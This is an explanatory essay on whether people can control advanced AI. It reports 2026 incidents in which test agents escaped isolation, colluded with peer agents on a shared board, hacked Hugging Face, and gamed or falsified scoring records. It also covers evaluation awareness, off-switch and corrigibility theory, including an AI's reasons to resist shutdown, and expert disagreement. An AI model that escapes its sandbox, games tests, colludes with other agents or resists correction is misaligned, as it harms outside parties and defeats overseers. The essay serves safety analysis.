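### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested the cybersecurity skills of several models, with some of the usual safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this.

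Many of the agents were working on tasks that may have been impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198. The agents used a shared server as a message board to look for ways to cheat.

Two METR researchers and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research investigated independently and found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents were mostly trying to find out how the test would score them. They had worked out how to produce the right answers but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI says that its scorer made no such check, so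 the attack did not improve their results.

OpenAI had several chances to notice. The dates in the table come from its blog post and the longer technical report it published the same day.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file | None |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incidents remained unaware of the board's significance |
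| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents in a test | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 5 July | After the server failed, staff found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it | OpenAI took the server offline, closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Agents set up a new message board and attacked Hugging Face | None until 19 July |
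| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

By then the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. They had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alert. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

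These dates give some support to Christiano's side of the argument. The failure appeared early in a weaker form. Sixty days passed between the first request for a missing file and the attack, and people saw part of the problem at least three times. OpenAI also had a tool that probably would have caught it. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it was not running any such monitor on these tests. That estimate may be slightly optimistic, because it describes the system as it was in late August, after OpenAI had studied the incident for weeks.

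Early warnings helped little because nobody put them together. Christiano had predicted something like this in 2022, when he wrote that developers could build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing would force them to solve it in time.

The repair of 5 July is the best evidence for Yudkowsky, who had warned that a problem may come back after a first patch suppresses it. OpenAI closed the routes it had found, but the agents found others within about a day of the tests restarting. The patch had not changed their tendency to look for workarounds, which OpenAI said training had probably strengthened. In one training run, agents tried to tamper with their surroundings more and more often, and some earned a reward by doing so. One agent that had to recreate a piece of software broke into the testing system, copied the original and received a high score.

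Mistakes can also outlast the system that made them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a separate test on 19 July, in which another internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to give itself administrator access. Developers who hope to use one generation of AI to check the next therefore need to know what the earlier generation left behind.

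The incident also weakens the hope that many AIs will keep one another in check. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. They often recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but thought it would help their "peers". A few refused, and some tried to stop others from moving private data. These agents ran on only two models and had mostly the same goal, so AIs from different companies with different goals might behave differently.

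After the attack, OpenAI locked away the experimental model and moved risky work to more isolated systems. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI is also changing what it rewards, so that a model can score well by reporting that a task is broken. This last change seems the most important because it addresses the tendency behind the attack, not just the route the attack took.

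The attack shows that people can lose control of AI agents well below superintelligence, at least for days. It is much weaker evidence about an AI that is trying to deceive its overseers. Wijk and colleagues found that agents researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, but in every case they saw, the written reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer, not people. The agents also left messages that investigators could read afterwards. They were trying to get a better test score, and OpenAI took eight days to notice the attack. The same delay could have been disastrous if the agents had been trying to spread and stay hidden.

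Outsiders know this much partly because OpenAI let three investigators work on its premises for six days. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important without a note in the text. They did not assess OpenAI's response. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the root causes.

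### Anthropic's breaches and the pauses that followed

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside partner had set up a test environment wrongly, which left the models connected to the internet. As at OpenAI, the models were running without their cyber safeguards. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that the tests went back to April. At least three months therefore passed between the earliest test and the disclosure, though Anthropic may have noticed something sooner.

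On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so a wrong setting doesn't explain this case. Anthropic blamed its own security practices and two alignment faults, which it described as "motivated reasoning, and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task", according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

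Anthropic audited these models before release, as it does every major model, but its later assessment said the auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". This failure should worry gradualists more than the breaches do. Their case depends on tests finding faults in one generation before people build the next, and here the tests missed a serious fault that real events then exposed. Anthropic has since added tests for this behaviour, including a deliberately faulty task with no permitted solution.

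Both companies also paused some of their work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly suspended its own. It also paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, according to OODA Loop, but some environments stayed closed until people could review them or better monitoring was ready. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August. It covered reinforcement learning on models OpenAI meant to release. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold longer.

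The new precautions did not prevent another escape. On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the restrictions on its internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had announced a much wider pause, covering nearly all training, testing and other use of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The public response came at most five days after the escape, whereas in July it came ten days after the first intrusion into Hugging Face. Two cases are too few to show that OpenAI is getting faster, and the September escape was much smaller.

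Three days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is how iterative safety work should go, with a test finding the fault before release and the company giving up the release in response. But the fault closely resembles the one behind the July attack, so two months of corrections had not removed it from the newest model.

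These pauses are evidence against the view that companies will never stop for safety. But they were partial, and each company decided for itself when to start again. They also followed public embarrassment or a clear test result, and a fault that produced neither would not have prompted a pause. Similarly, the public record contains only the faults that somebody found, so we can't use it to work out what share of all faults people find.

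### When a model can tell that it is being tested

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It makes learning from mistakes harder, since a model may behave well in a test only because it recognised the test.

Models have been able to tell tests from real use for some time. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of tests and records of real use and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a group of people and 50% for guessing. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, also in 2025, the model said it suspected a test in about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to this suspicion,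 the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. Newer models are probably better at recognizing tests.

As a rough calculation, suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model would seriously misbehave when it saw an opportunity. If each audit had a 50% chance of exposing such a model, its chance of passing ten in a row would be 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand. Ten clean audits would then reduce the developer's estimate from 20% to about 0.02%.

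Now suppose the model recognises nine audits in ten and behaves well in those. It reveals itself in only 5% of audits and passes all ten with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. The same ten clean results now reduce the 20% only to

(0.2 × 0.60) ÷ (0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8) ≈ 13%

Clean audits are less reassuring if the audits resemble one another. If there is a 90% chance that the model recognises all of them and a 10% chance that it recognises none, ten clean results leave the developer's estimate of the risk at about 18%, barely lower than before.

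In the July attack, by contrast, the agents knew they were in a test and behaved worse. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and that about 7% of the records contained falsified entries. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise its surroundings in the same kind of test. When the model had the instructions and software that normally surround a model in ChatGPT, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. So a test can make a model look either more or less dangerous than it would be in ordinary use, and developers have to guess how it will behave outside the test.

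A model can also make the opposite mistake and take the real world for a test. Anthropic says that in most of its cybersecurity tests the model has no internet connection and is told so. If someone sets up a test wrongly and the model does have a connection, it might believe what it was told and treat a real company's computers as part of the exercise.

Developers can make tests more realistic, partly by building them from records of real use, and can monitor models in use as well as testing them. They can also read a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, for as long as that reasoning remains informative. These methods should work reasonably well for everyday faults, since ordinary tasks are easy to imitate. The situation that worries Yudkowsky, in which an AI has a real chance to take over, is much harder to imitate. Testers would have to convince the AI that the chance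 was real, and an AI capable of taking over would probably check whether it was before acting.

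## Could an AI that cannot be forced still choose to accept correction?

An AI that could take over might defeat every restraint people put on it, and tests might not reveal in advance what it would do. People could still keep control of it if its own aims led it to let them. A corrigible superintelligence would have to let people stop or change it even when it disagreed, whereas parents care for infants without taking correction from them. The hard part is explaining why a system that knows more than its overseers would accept their correction.

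### Why an uncertain AI would ask first

In 1951 Alan Turing suggested that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Russell expects a machine with a fixed objective to resist shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which he co-wrote, describes one answer, a machine that tries to do whatever is most valuable to a person but isn't sure what that is.

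In their game, the machine is considering some action. It can act at once without permission, switch itself off, or defer, which means announcing the action and waiting. If it defers, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the drug company's research AI is considering a higher dose in a trial. The dose would cure patients faster but make them feel sick, and the AI doesn't know how the managers would weigh one against the other. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the change is worth +10 to them and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. If the managers never make a mistake, the AI's options have these values:

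- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the managers will stop the change only if it would be bad for them. Even if the AI is 99% sure that the change is good, deferring is worth 9.9 and acting at once is worth 9.7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a faultless person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

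The AI has to treat the person's decision as evidence about what the person wants. If a storm instead cut the power half the time, regardless of what the action was worth, waiting would be worth −1 and the AI would do better to switch itself off. Soares and colleagues had earlier tried adjusting an AI's objective so that it would allow shutdown. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this can at best make the AI indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

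### When the person makes mistakes

Real managers sometimes block a good change or allow a bad one. If they choose wrongly with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−20) × e = 6 − 14e

Deferring is still the best option as long as the managers err less than about 43% of the time. But if the AI becomes certain that the change is worth +10, acting at once is worth 10 and deferring is worth only 10(1 − e), where e is the managers' error rate. This is because the managers can no longer give the AI useful information and might wrongly refuse. The table shows how confident the AI must be before acting without asking is the better choice.

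| Managers' error rate | Value of deferring at 60% confidence | Confidence above which acting at once is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | None |
| 1% | 5.9 | 99.5% |
| 5% | 5.3 | 97.4% |
| 20% | 3.2 | 88.9% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. It would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch, since the car's task is clear and the child's judgement is poor. That reasoning is sensible for a car, but a superintelligence might apply it to adults.

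They also derive a formula for a machine whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve. The advantage of deferring over the machine's next best option is

σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here μ is the machine's best estimate of the action's value, and σ², the variance, measures its uncertainty about that value. s is how much the person's chance of approving rises, on average, as the action gets better, and c is the chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The machine therefore does better by deferring when it is unsure and the person tends to approve good actions and reject bad ones. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs the machine might hold and any kind of human error, and finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

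Even perfectly rational managers can also make mistakes because they lack information. If the AI has seen patient records that they haven't, they might refuse a change that the records would have persuaded them to approve. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to situations that the players can't fully observe. But missing information can also be a reason to keep the switch, because the managers may know something that the AI doesn't. An AI that understood their values perfectly could still do something disastrous if it lacked one important fact.

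Developers can't solve the problem just by keeping the AI very unsure of what people want, because it would then often propose the wrong actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the resulting loss was greater when the AI had more actions to choose from. This is a concern for controlling a superintelligence, which would have an enormous number of options.

### Fully updated deference

In the game, the machine can learn what the person wants only by letting the person decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then choose for itself. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the alignment theory website Arbital, develops this into a general objection.

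Suppose an AI has narrowed down what people want to two equally likely possibilities, and the programmers are about to shut it down. It expects that they know which possibility is right and would achieve an outcome worth 6 without it. Pursuing the right one itself would be worth 10 and the wrong one 0, so a guess is worth 5 on average. A compromise that partly satisfies both might be worth 4. If these are its only options, the AI lets the programmers shut it down. But if it can avoid shutdown, observe people until it knows the answer and then act, it can expect an outcome worth nearly 10.

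An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist even while it is still uncertain. Its uncertainty leads it to study people, which it can do without obeying them.

Designing the AI to believe it can never find out what people want would not keep it deferring to them. It defers only because it expects people's behaviour to reflect what is really valuable, and if their behaviour does reflect this, the AI can learn it by watching them. If nothing could ever settle what is valuable, according to Arbital, the AI would average over the possibilities and act as if it had a fixed objective.

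Whether this matters depends on what the AI ends up believing. If it has correctly learned what people value and knows the relevant facts, it may serve them better by ignoring a mistaken order. Some defenders of the approach therefore say that fully updated deference is a problem only if the AI learns the wrong values, and that more capable AIs will make fewer mistakes. But an AI can learn the wrong values from good evidence if it starts with a bad theory of how behaviour reveals them. For example, an AI that has decided you love vanilla ice cream might conclude, when you ask for chocolate, that you are embarrassed about your real tastes.

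An AI can also be uncertain about the wrong thing. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but doesn't know which colour that is. It would have a reason to listen to people about colours but not to their objections to the paperclips.

The objection shows that uncertainty can't replace a correct way of learning what people value, at least for an AI that can learn nearly everything it wants to know. It is less damaging for AIs that still have a lot to learn, because the approach might work on them for long enough to be useful, particularly if research on human values keeps pace with AI. But even an AI that had learned the right values would take the final decision away from people, as at the delegated end of Yampolskiy's scale. Some people would accept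 that, even though they would no longer control the AI.

### Making deference a disposition

Developers could train an AI to accept correction even when it is sure that people are wrong, rather than hoping it will work out that it should defer. Human officials regularly defer in this way. A judge, for example, may apply a law even when she is sure it is foolish.

A simple reward for deferring would not be enough. If the managers err 5% of the time, an AI that is certain of a gain of 10 loses only 0.5 on average by asking them, so a bonus of 1 would persuade it to ask. But if the action were worth 1,000, the AI would lose 50 on average by asking, and the same bonus would be far too small. The AI would be least willing to accept correction when it thought the most was at stake. So it would have to treat accepting correction as a rule that it doesn't weigh against other goods.

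Developers would also have to specify what the rule covers. An AI could leave its off switch untouched but mislead its managers so they never want to press it, or it could build a successor without one. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* suggests that the AI should let people observe and correct it because it believes its own formula for deferring might be mistaken. This would be closer to humility than to ordinary uncertainty, which the AI can resolve by collecting evidence. The idea may have a simple core that doesn't require a full account of human values, but it is difficult to turn into a precise design.

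Training can start without such a design. Developers could put an AI through thousands of cases in which people wrongly tell it to stop, and reward it for stopping and honestly reporting its disagreement. It is usually easier to see whether an AI has stopped than whether it has learned what people value. But nearly all of these cases would arise while people could still force it to stop. As with the club treasurer who has only ever looked after £200, good behaviour in these cases is weak evidence of what the AI would do if people could not force it to stop.

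### Is AI easy to control?

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are much more optimistic about training. In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023) quotes their comparison with raising children. Parents and society can influence a child's brain only from outside, through role models, rewards and punishments, yet most people turn out reasonably well. But AI developers can see and change every connection in a network. They use gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each connection would affect the network's errors, then adjusts all the connections to reduce those errors.

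Belrose and Pope think gradient descent would remove a secret plan to kill people. The circuits that held the plan would not improve the AI's performance, so gradient descent would turn them into circuits that did. Developers can also repeat an experiment as often as they like and reset the AI's memory each time, which nobody can do with a child.

These are real advantages, but seeing every connection does not mean understanding what the connections do. Byrnes says it might take decades to satisfyingly explain why a language model answered "apple" and not "banana", while an aircraft's designers could probably explain fairly soon why it tilts left in unusually thin air. A commenter on Byrnes's post expected researchers to have good tools for such questions within ten years. Gradient descent is so useful because it works without any such explanation, but this also means that developers can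 change a model's behaviour without knowing what they have changed inside it.

Gradient descent also responds only to differences that affect the training score. If an honest AI and a scheming one gave the same answers throughout training, they would get the same score, and training would not favor the honest one. Belrose and Pope can reply that scheming uses capacity that could have improved the score. This may be true of an elaborate plan, but an AI that can already plan for its ordinary work might need little extra capacity to scheme.

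In a comment on the same post, Sam Marks agrees that developers have several advantages over parents but worries about how training rewards an AI. Suppose people press a thumbs-up button whenever they are happy with its answers. If people's happiness and button presses always go together in training, the AI could come to value either one. The difference would matter once it could press the button itself or fool the people who press it. Marks is optimistic about AIs that are not much smarter than people, and suspects that Belrose and Pope mostly have such systems in mind.

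Belrose and Pope disagree with Marks even about what counts as control. Belrose and Pope describe jailbreaks as a way of controlling an AI, because people use them to make it do something. Marks answers that the developer wanted a model that would never say racist things, and a user made it say them anyway, which means the user controlled the model rather than the developer.

Belrose and Pope also expect each generation of controllable AI to help control the next. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, accepts this if each generation aligns its successor. But if people only prevented each one from doing harm, every AI in the chain might be waiting for a task too hard for anyone to oversee.

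### Would future systems learn in the same way?

Byrnes thinks the most powerful AIs may work more like human brains than like language models, in which case much of the evidence from language models would not apply. A language model's connections normally stay fixed while it answers a question, but a brain changes as it thinks. Someone lying in bed can make progress in string theory without any new information, so controlling what such an AI sees might not give people much control over what it learns. Experiments would also be less reliable, because even reading a newspaper would change the AI slightly. And people can keep a desire secret for years without their brains erasing it, which suggests that some kinds of learning don't remove hidden aims.

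In her reply under Byrnes's post, Belrose said that the case holds for a wide range of systems, not only language models, as long as developers can adjust them directly. Developers could let an AI learn during their experiments and see how it changed, interrupt its reasoning, return it to an earlier state or make it explain itself in ordinary language. She sees no reason why continuous learning should make alignment harder without also making the AI less capable.

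Belrose is right that continuous learning doesn't take away all of the developers' advantages, but some of them are weaker than she suggests, because written reasoning can be unreliable and an AI may recognise an experiment. Byrnes says that anyone who thinks brain-like AI would be easy to control needs a separate argument, though he doesn't claim to have shown that it would be uncontrollable.

The breaches of 2026 also make 1% look too confident, because they happened even though OpenAI and Anthropic could see and adjust every connection in the models responsible. But the breaches don't show that retraining would fail to fix such faults, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not mainly trying to avoid being retrained.

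Byrnes would be pessimistic even if control had an easy technical solution, because somebody might not use it. A person who badly wanted to win a war or make a fortune might build an AI that pursued the same goal just as intensely. Others might think it wrong to create minds that only serve. These are reasons to doubt that people will achieve control in time under competition, but they don't bear on whether control is possible in principle.

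### Seven ways to serve an ant

Suppose training works and a superintelligence sincerely wants to do what people want. Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that people might still be unable to tell it what to do, because it would have options that nobody had imagined and that human concepts didn't fit. No human can give an example of such an option, so he imagines that ants had somehow aligned humans with the ants' wishes, and describes how this might go in seven fictional memoirs.

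| What the humans do for the ants | What happens |
|---|---|
| Only tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | The humans never study disease, and an epidemic destroys colonies |
| Whatever gives them the satisfaction of killing anteaters near ants | They farm anteaters and release them beside colonies in order to kill them |
| The same tasks as before, though they may study the world in their free time | They identify a deadly fungus but don't treat it |
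| Give the ants information, without intervening | They can tell ants where food is but can't explain infection |
| Act on their own theories, but only in ways that ants recognise | They lead infected ants away but can't use an antifungal, so many colonies die |
| Anything that leaves ant hills and the ants' surroundings unchanged | They spread through the galaxy to protect ants that can never leave Earth |
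| Whatever they think ants would want if ants understood the options | A divided council decides to send some ants travelling at close to the speed of light |

The anteater farms show why an off switch might not be enough. Ants could not have foreseen the farms or understood them afterwards. They would see humans killing anteaters and have no reason to object. In terms of the off-switch game, their error rate would be close to 100% in the cases that mattered most.

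The last arrangement is the most respectful of the ants' wishes, but it may depend on a question that has no answer. An ant that understood relativity would be so different from an ordinary ant that we might learn little from its preferences about what ordinary ants want. If the council instead maximised the ants' pleasure, it would be following its own view of what is good for them.

Unlike ants, people can ask questions and can understand infection once somebody explains it, so an AI that only gave advice could help people far more than the humans in the fourth memoir help ants. Conitzer considers whether people could follow a superintelligence with effort and help. He doubts it, partly because physicists still have no good intuitive picture of quantum mechanics after a century. But engineers build reliable lasers without one, so people can sometimes judge a proposal by its results even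 when they can't picture how it works.

Conitzer assumes that alignment is technically possible, so the memoirs are not evidence that it isn't. They challenge the stronger sense of control, in which people set goals and reliably achieve them. He acknowledges that people who only wanted to prevent a catastrophe might settle for one of the restricted arrangements, even though they would miss many benefits. He also suggests that aligning a superintelligence really well might require solving all the major problems of philosophy, such as whether there are objective facts about right and wrong. He doesn't consider the task hopeless, and compares it to problems that computer scientists can't solve efficiently in general but handle well enough in practice.

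### Would a willing AI stay willing?

Remmelt Ellen, building on the work of the philosopher Forrest Landry, argues that even a willing AI would eventually become deadly. The argument is about AI that has become self-sufficient, so that machines run the mines and factories that make their own parts. In outline, it goes like this:

1. The parts of a self-sufficient AI wear out, so it must keep making new ones.
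2. The parts and the software vary over time. Variants whose effects on the world help to maintain or copy them become more common.
3. Machines need different conditions from people. Making computer chips, for example, takes extreme heat and toxic chemicals.
4. No control system can detect and correct all the effects that the machines have on their surroundings.
5. So the machines gradually change the Earth to suit themselves, until people can no longer live on it.

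Nobody has to intend this, just as no dinosaur intended to evolve feathers. Russell's argument, by contrast, is about a machine that protects itself to achieve a goal. Ellen thinks selection would eventually overcome whatever aims the machines started with, including a sincere wish to protect people.

The fourth premise seems too weak for the conclusion. A thermostat can't track every molecule in a room, but it can keep the temperature steady. To keep people alive, a control system would only have to correct the effects that threaten them, and the premise doesn't show that this is impossible. Ellen rightly asks whether the control that is possible falls short of what is necessary, but answering that would require estimates of both.

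Selection also needs variations that last, and engineers can suppress many of them. Suppose a machine keeps three copies of a program, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corruption, and follows the majority. The machine can go wrong only if at least two copies are corrupted, which has a probability of about three in a million. Ellen could fairly reply that this protects the software but not the air and water around a factory, though machines that wanted to protect people could monitor those as well.

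One critic asked why the machines wouldn't move to another part of the solar system. Ellen answered that the machines would have no way to make every one of them leave, and that those that stayed would have an advantage. The critic then pointed to India, where many Hindus have refused to eat cattle for centuries although cattle are a useful source of meat, as evidence that a more intelligent species can restrain itself for a long time. But another commenter suggested that the custom helps poor families, who can let a cow graze on other people's land. If so, the custom may have lasted partly because it was useful, and machines might get no similar benefit from protecting people.

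The argument's timescale also limits what it can show about control in the near future. In *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, Ellen defines AI as safe if it keeps conditions on Earth within the range people need to survive, and defines the long term as forever in theory and more than a thousand years in practice. A constant yearly risk of catastrophe eventually adds up to a near certainty, but the total can stay low if the yearly risk falls fast enough. If the risk were 1% in the first year and halved every year after, the total would stay below 2% forever. To show that catastrophe is inevitable, Landry and Ellen would have to show that even a superintelligence trying to protect people could not keep reducing the risk this way.

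## Why do informed people disagree, and what do they conclude should be done?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the chances that well-known people have given for an AI catastrophe. The estimates range from less than 0.01% (LeCun) to 99.9% (Yampolskiy), and include 10% to 20% (Hinton), 46% (Christiano) and above 95% (Yudkowsky). Some of these people mean extinction and others mean a permanent loss of power, but these different definitions can't explain a ten-thousandfold difference.

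In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) thinks informed people disagree because they start from different assumptions and need different amounts of evidence to be convinced. In the early twentieth century, the leading scientists Arrhenius and Ångström reached opposite conclusions about whether human emissions would warm the climate because each trusted a different simple model, and satisfactory models came decades later. Predictions about superintelligence still depend on simple models, so competent people can know the same facts and disagree. Some people attribute the disagreement to self-interest, which Nielsen finds too glib because many worried researchers have given up fortunes and sceptics want to stay alive as much as anyone.

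### Which premises each side accepts

Yampolskiy claims to prove that control is impossible in principle. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) makes a narrower claim. It predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods", but says a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent this. Amadori, in *The Three Filters*, also considers the technical problem very hard. Amadori works for ControlAI, which campaigns for international limits on superintelligence, but writes in a personal capacity.

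Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that the problem may turn out to be easy, hard or unsolvable, and that if it is unsolvable, the company should collect the evidence and raise the alarm. In 2026, OpenAI kept developing more capable models but shelved one that failed its tests, which fits a similar view. LeCun expects engineers to make AI safe by refining it, as they did with aircraft.

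The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks the question is premature. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether one is possible, and that larger language models won't be nearly enough.

| Who | Can people control a superintelligence? | What should happen now? |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | No, not even in principle | Nobody should build one |
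| MIRI and Amadori | Not with anything like current methods | Governments should stop everyone from building one |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Unknown | Developers should continue, test each model and slow down if necessary |
| LeCun | Yes, through ordinary engineering | No special restraint |
| Newport | Premature, since nobody knows how to build one | Somebody should make the companies behave responsibly |

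These premises don't settle what to do. Newport considers superintelligence remote but still wants intervention, because he thinks the pursuit of it makes companies reckless. The Hugging Face attack supports him on this point. He compares the tests that led to it to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway in the hope that one wins a navigation contest.

His case that superintelligence is remote is weaker. He dismisses the idea that AI systems will design their own successors as a story futurists have told since the 1960s. But an idea isn't false because it is old, and AI systems now do a growing share of AI research.

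People can also become more worried without giving up their earlier arguments. Christiano made much of the case for gradual progress. By September 2026, he saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). He can consistently believe that people could solve the problem step by step and that they are running out of time to do it.

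### What researchers say when asked

Large surveys of AI researchers have mostly asked related questions, not whether people could control a superintelligence. The closest question comes from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Respondents read a summary of Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and were then asked, "How hard do you think this problem is, compared to other problems in AI?" Of those who answered, 36% chose "harder" and 21% chose "much harder".

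Most respondents thought this problem was harder than others in AI, but a harder problem can still be solvable. Just over half also called it very important or among the most important in the field. Yet respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems, perhaps because many expected advanced AI to be a long way off.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to nearly 20,000 researchers and analysed 1,580 responses. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that future AI progress would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. AI Impacts also asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. Of the respondents,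 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

Only about one in ten of those invited replied. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored an invitation to the 2023 survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she said such surveys may attract more junior people who are eager to be heard. The 2024 survey probably also included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less.

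The wording of a question also affects the answers. In the 2024 survey, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2098. An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. Their estimates of extinction risk are probably no more precise.

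The news site Cybernews conducted a more recent but much smaller survey of 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, 69.6% thought superintelligence would require a technological breakthrough, which gives Newport some support. But nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, and another 15.7% wanted to suspend it temporarily. These percentages add up to about 125%, so at least about a quarter of the respondents must have thought superintelligence would require a breakthrough and still wanted development slowed or paused.

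Some experts may be optimistic because they don't know the arguments that AI is dangerous. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom were unfamiliar with scalable oversight and with *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals would often seek the same means, such as resources. Only about ten of the 111 were safety researchers. People who already believe AI is dangerous are more likely to enter safety research, so safety researchers' familiarity with the arguments doesn't show that they have judged those arguments correctly.

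### A ban, narrower tools or a slower pace

In October 2025, several Nobel laureates and celebrities signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until experts agree that developers can build it safely. In his interview with The World, Tegmark defended a ban by pointing to human cloning, which people found disgusting and eventually banned even though it could have been very profitable. However, a country that refuses to build a superintelligence might fall behind its rivals, a risk it doesn't face when it refuses to clone people.

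Such a ban could last a long time. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes a finding that some experts considered a loss of control within several years implausible, while others thought it likely. The paper recommends trying to estimate how likely each promising control method is to succeed, which would at least give experts something more definite to agree on.

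Amadori argues that a plan for surviving superintelligence must avoid three disasters: a war between nuclear powers, an AI that kills everyone, and a permanent dictatorship by whoever controls the AI. A technical solution to alignment would prevent only one of them. Amadori therefore wants countries to agree to stop or slow progress towards superintelligence and to monitor one another, and wants many more people to understand what is at stake.

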